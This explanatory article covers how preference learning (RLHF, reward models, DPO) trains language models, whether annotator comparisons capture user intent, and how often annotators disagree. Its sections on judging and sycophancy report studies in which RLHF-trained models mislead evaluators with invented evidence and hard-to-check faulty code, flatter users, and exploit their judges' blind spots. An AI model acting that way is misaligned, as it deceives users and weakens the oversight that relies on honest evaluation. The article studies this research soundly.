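# Does preference learning transfer human intent to language models, and what does it cost in ability?

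## How preference learning trains a language model

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgements to create an automatic way of scoring any answer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage of the procedure. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight changes in data collection, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

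### What a base model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous corpus, mostly web text, and adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the text so far. A model with this training and no other is a base model.

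The formula covers only text and its likely continuation, with no term for a user or a request. Lambert's example prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins correctly with George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray search query and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full instruction and preference training, answers the prompt with the same name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

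Sometimes the base model doesn't follow the request at all. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example in which the prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 generated three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, since one writing assignment often follows another on a web page.

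Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call the problem an objective mismatch, because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of language, while the user has a particular goal. For many tasks, the model cannot be trained on that goal directly because nobody can write it as a formula. They give the example of humour, where a person who cannot define what makes a joke funny can still write a good one or pick the funnier of two. The stages of RLHF use both abilities.

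### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected through a screening test. Most of the prompts came from users of its commercial interface and some from the contractors, and over 96% of the data was in English. For about 13,000 prompts in the training set, contractors wrote the kind of answer the model should give. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it makes the model more likely to respond to a prompt with an answer.

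In this stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes over the data. Its predictions of unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings of its answers kept rising. This suggests that how well a model predicts the contractors' wording is an unreliable proxy for how much the contractors like its answers.

Imitation is also limited because its examples show only answers to copy, whereas comparisons also show answers to avoid. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

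The next step compresses these verdicts into a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. OpenAI used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its word-predicting output with a single score. What links scores to verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

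$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1.0 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3.0 predicts 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

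averaged over all pairs. Suppose the model currently puts answer A ahead of answer B by 1.0. A verdict for A costs 0.31, and a verdict for B costs 1.31. If annotators choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the average cost is lowest almost exactly at a gap of 1.0, so disagreement among annotators ends up as a small gap between scores. There was plenty of it to absorb, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

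Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

### Optimising the policy without letting it drift

The last stage trains the language model itself through reinforcement learning. In this setting the model is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. OpenAI had the policy answer about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model, rather than the contractors, scored each complete answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

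That substitution is only as good as the reward model, which learned from a limited range of answers, most of them samples from the supervised model. Far from that range its scores are extrapolations. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

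The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty is also there to preserve variety and stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

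This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

If a prompt has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and the better one's reward is 1.0 higher, then setting $\beta$ to 0.5 multiplies the better answer's odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and raises its probability from 50% to 88%. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability would rise to 73%, which matches the annotators' own split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would exceed 99.99%, and the answer that a quarter of annotators preferred would almost never appear. The result depends just as much on the reference model. If that model gives the better answer only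 a 1% chance, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to only about 7%. RLHF in this form mostly reweights what the model could already produce, which fits Lambert's view that post-training (all the training that comes after pretraining) draws out abilities already in the base model. He thinks that view holds for lighter training recipes and less well for the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models.

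PPO only approximates the solution, because computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining updates into this stage to recover performance lost on public benchmarks, and InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this mixture.

To test the result of this training, contractors compared the models' answers to new prompts from users whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They preferred it 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples that helps it follow instructions. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

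The 71% figure is fairer because part of the raw model's handicap is that it has no cue to answer, and a well-chosen prefix supplies one. Two of the authors each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. Neither figure isolates the effect of preference learning, since InstructGPT had also been through SFT. The ranking of the systems is more informative about that effect. From worst to best, the judges ranked raw GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the supervised model, and the models trained against the reward model, so the comparisons added something that the demonstrations had not. The judges came largely from the group whose preferences had trained the model, but contractors who had produced no training data ranked the systems in much the same way.

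### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model, a policy, a reference model and a stream of fresh samples, and the reinforcement learning step is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution makes much of this machinery avoidable. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward function, namely the one for which it would be optimal. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else. Let $\rho_w$ be the winning answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ the same ratio for the losing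 answer. The loss on one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It gives the same result in the two-answer example. With $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that has moved from 50–50 to 88–12 implies a reward of 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the other. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted preference is 73%, as before.

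For each pair, DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO.

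DPO and PPO share an optimum, but real training runs may still produce different results. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes and so gets scores for answers that no annotator saw. Open developers widely adopted DPO from late 2023, after finding that it needed a lower learning rate. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning has nonetheless continued to give better results where developers can afford the infrastructure, although he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

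### Preference learning in current pipelines

InstructGPT had no post-training beyond its three stages. Today, post-training includes both preference learning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running tests on code. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, mainly on checkable problems and used general preference rewards only to refine the model in a final stage that combined both kinds of reward.

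The order of training stages is not settled. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) run RLHF first, then separate rounds for strict instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They score mathematics with fast symbolic rules, code by running it, which is slower, and alignment and creative writing with a reward model. They report that RLHF also improved reasoning, partly, they think, because it made answers less verbose. Their models are small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

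Other developers train specialist models in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a separate expert for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns to match the experts' probabilities on text the student generates, a step known as on-policy distillation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a dedicated "alignment teacher", trained mainly with RLHF on data that include newly collected preferences. In such a pipeline, human judgments pass through one more model before reaching the released model than they did in InstructGPT.

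*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also changes the judge, replacing the Bradley–Terry scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that scores two answers for helpfulness and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it on human preference data and synthetic safety examples, citing earlier findings that such judges generalise better and are harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative judge of this type compares every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt, and good answers that are concise receive a bonus. People still supply examples for training the judge, but the judge produces the verdicts used to train the policy, in far greater numbers than human contractors could.

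Human input can be reduced further, to a written text. As Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023, a language model can label pairs of answers for a quality such as harmlessness, while people supply only the rubric it applies. Constitutional AI, the method of Claude's developer Anthropic, works this way, using a written list of principles. A newer variant uses rubrics for individual prompts, breaking quality into criteria that a language model checks one by one. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but according to *PaperGym* (2026), it takes several calls to the judge model per answer, and a policy can exploit the judge's blind spots.

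By 2026, reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks had become a standard training stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). That study trained separately on each of five expert-built datasets, without a KL penalty. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses DPO, a preference-learning method, on pairs that its developers sorted by whether the outcome was correct. An algorithm's name in a technical report is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on anyone's preferences.

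These accounts come from developers that publish their recipes, mainly NVIDIA. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details. Outsiders know only the outline of the mixture behind ChatGPT or Claude.

In every version of preference learning that starts from human judgement, a person's intent affects what a user sees only after people have judged answers, those judgements have been turned into scores, and the model has been optimised using the scores. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to requests that strangers had written, so it is an open question whether the model learns the user's intent at all. If it does, it is also unclear whether the model follows that intent in situations that no annotator judged. Training also changes the parameters that store everything else the model can do, which raises the question of what abilities are lost.

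## Human intent and what a comparison between two answers records

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues aimed to make a language model act as its user intends. They include both the user's explicit instructions and implicit intentions that users rarely spell out, such as that the answer should be true and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

A developer could aim at something other than intent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets, which can call for different responses even to an ordinary request. Suppose a nurse types, "Write an email to my manager saying I'm quitting today."

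| Target | What the assistant does | The nurse's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | An email containing that sentence and little else |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | A polite resignation that she could actually send |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has drafted four such emails this year and sent none, so perhaps she would rather stay |
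| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Her contract requires a month's notice, so a later leaving date |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Help finding another job first, or help leaving at once if this one is making her ill |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | An email that takes account of the patients on tonight's shift |

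An assistant that followed only instructions would give people what they asked for even when they did not want the result, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, at least have the advantage that a machine can observe them. Gabriel objects that people often choose what harms them, that some of their preferences concern other people's private lives, and that people who have had little learn to want little. Inferring goals from behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour equally well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

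Intentions can also be foolish or cruel. Gabriel favours values, expressed as principles that let users give directions within limits. Ouyang and colleagues cite his distinctions and write that they aimed at the user's inferred intention "for simplicity".

A comparison between two answers fits none of the six neatly. It resembles a revealed preference because it is observed behaviour, but the behaviour is the annotator's, not that of the user whose intention is at issue. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more generally that the target a reward encodes depends on how developers learn the reward. Inferring it from what people do gives revealed preferences, while trying to correct for people's cognitive biases comes closer to informed preferences.

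### From a comparison to an intention

To treat an annotator's verdict as evidence of what a user meant, a developer has to assume four things:

1. The annotator can tell what the user meant.
2. The annotator can judge which answer serves that purpose better.
3. The annotator has a settled preference between the answers.
4. The annotator reports that preference.

None of these has to hold every time, but failures that consistently favour the worse answer do more harm than random ones. Suppose that, when all four hold, 90% of verdicts favour the better of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between their scores. If coin flips replace half of the verdicts, the better answer still wins 70% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 0.85 but the better answer still ranks higher. If that half instead always goes to the more confident answer, and that answer is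 the worse one, the better answer wins only 45% of the time. The reward model then ranks the pair in the wrong order, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes that error more certain.

### Knowing what the user meant

OpenAI asked its contractors to infer the intent behind each prompt and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The contractors had only the text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what a prompt's author meant, and that contractors could not see the context in which anyone would use the answer. An annotator who reads the nurse's request knows nothing about her contract or her unsent drafts. If one answer is a curt email and the other is a longer one with a reminder to check her notice period, the annotator has to guess which she would prefer.

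For many requests, annotators can easily guess what the writer wanted. But InstructGPT's main evaluation could not reveal their bad guesses, because the judges who preferred its answers to GPT-3's were also reading strangers' prompts. If the judges misread a prompt the same way the annotators had, the evaluation counted the misreading as a success.

The person who writes a prompt may not be the person who will use the answer. Some of OpenAI's customers were building products for other people. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

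When a user asks for something harmful, explicit and implicit intent conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. OpenAI asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even a contractor who understood the user perfectly could therefore prefer one answer when labelling and the other when evaluating.

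### Judging which answer serves the user

Annotators who understand a request may still be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with a reliable answer key. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests.

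Wen and colleagues used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and trained them with PPO after supervised fine-tuning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they simulated the reward. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the simulation rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59, against 0.63).

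People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

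| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Incorrect answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

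Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each set-up, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

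After RLHF, the models' mistakes were harder to catch. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier one often wrote nonsense or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version's arguments were consistent and its invented statistics plausible. Incorrect programs from the trained coding model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and their tangled structure made the error harder to find by reading the code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models did improve at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than a fault in the training code.

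These are narrow tasks with tight time limits, and evaluators gave verdicts on single answers rather than comparing two. Even so, the experiment shows that an annotator's ability to judge is not a fixed quantity that a developer can measure once before training. It depends on the answers, and training changes the answers. (What happens to true quality as that training gets heavier is a subject of its own.)

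### Having a settled preference

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, respondents' answers correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same question. Other researchers have found that people choose differently when the same medical odds are presented as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether annotations contain preferences before deciding how to combine them.

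They sort annotations by the strength of the signal. A genuine preference carries a strong signal because it tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. A constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, carries a partial signal. A non-attitude carries no signal, because the person had no preference and answered only because the task required it. A measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misread the task, also carries no signal.

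Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these classes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

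Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, and classed 57% of them as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they selected those cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentages don't describe annotations in general. They also based the classification partly on the content of the exchange, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. Scores on a long scale are also harder to keep steady than choices. A person who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 another might prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

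Their finding about direction matters more for reward models, because unstable ratings won't cancel out if they lean towards leniency. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out highly inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

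### Reporting the preference

Annotators are paid and follow instructions, and both affect what they report. InstructGPT sometimes hedges at length on questions with a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility. They acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors', since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

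Annotators can interpret even clear wording differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both could pass every consistency test, because each reliably measures something different. Because of cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so they have no second label to check against.

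Even an honest and well-understood verdict leaves out a lot, because the loss that trains a reward model uses only the order of the answers. An annotator who prefers the longer resignation email for its politeness and another who prefers it for its reminder about notice leave identical records. If both drafts invent a reason for leaving, one is still recorded as better. When evaluating models, OpenAI's contractors separately noted whether an answer made up facts or broke a constraint in the prompt, but the comparison doesn't include those notes.

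### When people approve of the wrong answer

Sycophancy is a harder problem, because it can arise even when people know what they want and report their preferences faithfully. A poet might ask for comments on a poem before entering it in a competition. One reply praises the poem, and another explains why the third stanza doesn't work. She knows what she meant by the request and can see that the criticism is more useful, but she likes the praise better and says so. The four assumptions allow for this, because none of them requires her to prefer the reply that she judges will better serve her purpose.

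The praise was the right answer judged by revealed preferences. But the definition of intent used for InstructGPT includes truthfulness as part of what the user implicitly wants, so the praise was the wrong answer by that definition if it was untrue.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that are now old. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

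To see whether human preferences encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though any single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, but when the two conflicted, people could still prefer the answer that agreed with the user.

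They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements. When a user held a misconception, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the persuasive answer, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users being flattered, so their mistakes look more like a failure to judge which answer was true than a preference for flattery.

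In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small trials with users had gone well, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because the update changed several things at once, OpenAI's own account can't isolate the effect of the ratings, which also covered single answers rather than comparisons. But the ratings came from the users themselves, who did not have to guess what a stranger meant,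 and the rewards still favoured behaviour OpenAI had not intended.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether preference training causes sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to how sycophancy was measured. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of open models from five families, covering successive stages of training. For each question they measured the lead, which is how far the model's log-probability for its own answer exceeded that for a suggested alternative, and the push, which is how much a suggestion reduced that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can overturn one model's lead of 1.5 but not another's lead of 4, even though it moves both models equally. Post-training increased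 the leads, so released models often changed their answers less than their base models did while giving the user's claim at least as much weight.

Measured this way, one kind of sycophancy comes from pretraining. Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Another kind appears after pretraining. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept it. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at equal levels of certainty.

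The tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so this does not show that preference learning causes it. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest at that stage, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, another open family, it grew through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues that found it grew mainly at the preference stage. The effect therefore depends on the training recipe. The main experiments by Yao and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

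In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that researchers had not evaluated how people perceive the answers. A changed answer on a multiple-choice test is at best indirect evidence that a user felt flattered or bothered.

### What RLHF claims, and what better judging can repair

Ouyang and colleagues have a reply to much of this, because they claim only to have shown that the technique can align a model with a particular reference group for a particular application. They do not claim that their contractors, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. If the goal is to match the group's best inferences about what users want, those inferences do not have to match each user's private intention.

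That is a fair description of what they demonstrated, and it answers the complaint that annotators aren't users, but it doesn't address the results of Wen and colleagues. A group that approves an answer after three minutes may reject it after an hour, and "the group's preference" could mean either verdict. Members of the group also disagree with each other, so it's unclear whose inference the model should match.

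Better procedures can help with particular weaknesses. Developers could give annotators more of the context around a prompt, or ask users directly if they allow for the bias seen in the GPT-4o episode. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items to find out which preferences are stable. More precise instructions would narrow what annotators take "helpful" to mean, but would also put more of the researchers' own views into the data.

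The ability to judge is the most important weakness to repair, and the evidence on repairing it is mixed. Longer deliberation by the people who provided labels did not protect later, hurried evaluators in the reading task studied by Wen and colleagues. One of the reward models used for that task had learned from people who judged without a time limit, but the policy trained against it produced the study's largest rise in wrong verdicts. Researchers have also proposed having language models write critiques or test cases for annotators, or argue opposing sides in front of them. Wen and colleagues note that most such work has not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

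Sharma and colleagues tried a method that took much less work with the Claude 2 reward model. Before each exchange, they inserted a request for truthful answers and an acknowledgement from the assistant. Selecting answers with the modified reward model produced less sycophancy than selecting with the original, which had left much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when the original reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers generated to be sycophantic, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. In many cases a truthful answer was among the candidates, but the original reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

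## How often annotators disagree, and why

Two annotators who judge the same pair of answers often disagree about which is better. Inter-annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict. If both must choose A or B and each flips a coin, they both pick A a quarter of the time and both pick B a quarter of the time, so they agree on 50% of pairs by chance. An agreement rate of 75% is therefore halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

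Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On an evenly split two-way choice, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores. A disagreement between 0 and 4 then counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

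Allowing ties lowers the rate at which annotators would agree by chance. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of annotations in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, are ties once the longest texts are removed. If two people chose at random, with a 26% chance of a tie and equal chances of A and B, they would agree only 34% of the time. An agreement rate of 65% would then give a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.30 if annotators had to pick a winner.

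Annotators also disagree more mildly when one calls a tie and another picks a winner. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained in-house experts and annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of them and named opposite winners on 4.5%. Leaving out ties raised these figures to 77% and 6.5%. The missing 16.5% are presumably pairs that only one group called a tie. If so, when both groups named a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time. Agreement in this small test could defensibly be reported as 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how ties are treated.

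### Agreement in practice

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group of judges, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, although they had not taken the screening test.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement and calls this poor. But that figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, whereas OpenAI's measures agreement among contractors. OpenAI also selected its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers and gave them detailed instructions. Anthropic chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that varied data from a crowd would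 be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked set, so some of the lower agreement resulted from a deliberate choice.

Agreement also varies by type of task. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four native English speakers with degrees judged each pair of responses. Their agreement averaged 67.0%, but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, about 1,000 American annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, with at least three people scoring each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, kept only the three most similar annotations for each answer and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped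 samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, the researchers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines may have helped people agree, but much of the rise came from removing annotators who disagreed with others and samples with conflicting scores.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included several of HelpSteer2's creators, re-examines the individual annotations, including those for samples left out of the published dataset. It measures agreement on which answer each annotator preferred, and reports a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. HelpSteer2's drop from 0.791 is due partly to restoring the excluded samples and partly to the change of measure. If one annotator scores two answers 3 and 4, and another scores them 4 and 3, their scores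 differ by only a point on each answer, yet they prefer opposite answers. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns from the preference, so 0.389 is the relevant figure.

Yan and colleagues also tested a judge built on GPT-4. It agreed with their experts on 64% of pairs and with the external annotators on 44%. It judged only 85 pairs, which the researchers had picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed on them. This biases the comparison against the AI judge when the researchers contrast its 64% with the 70% for human annotators to suggest that AI judges match experts less well.

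### Four sources of disagreement

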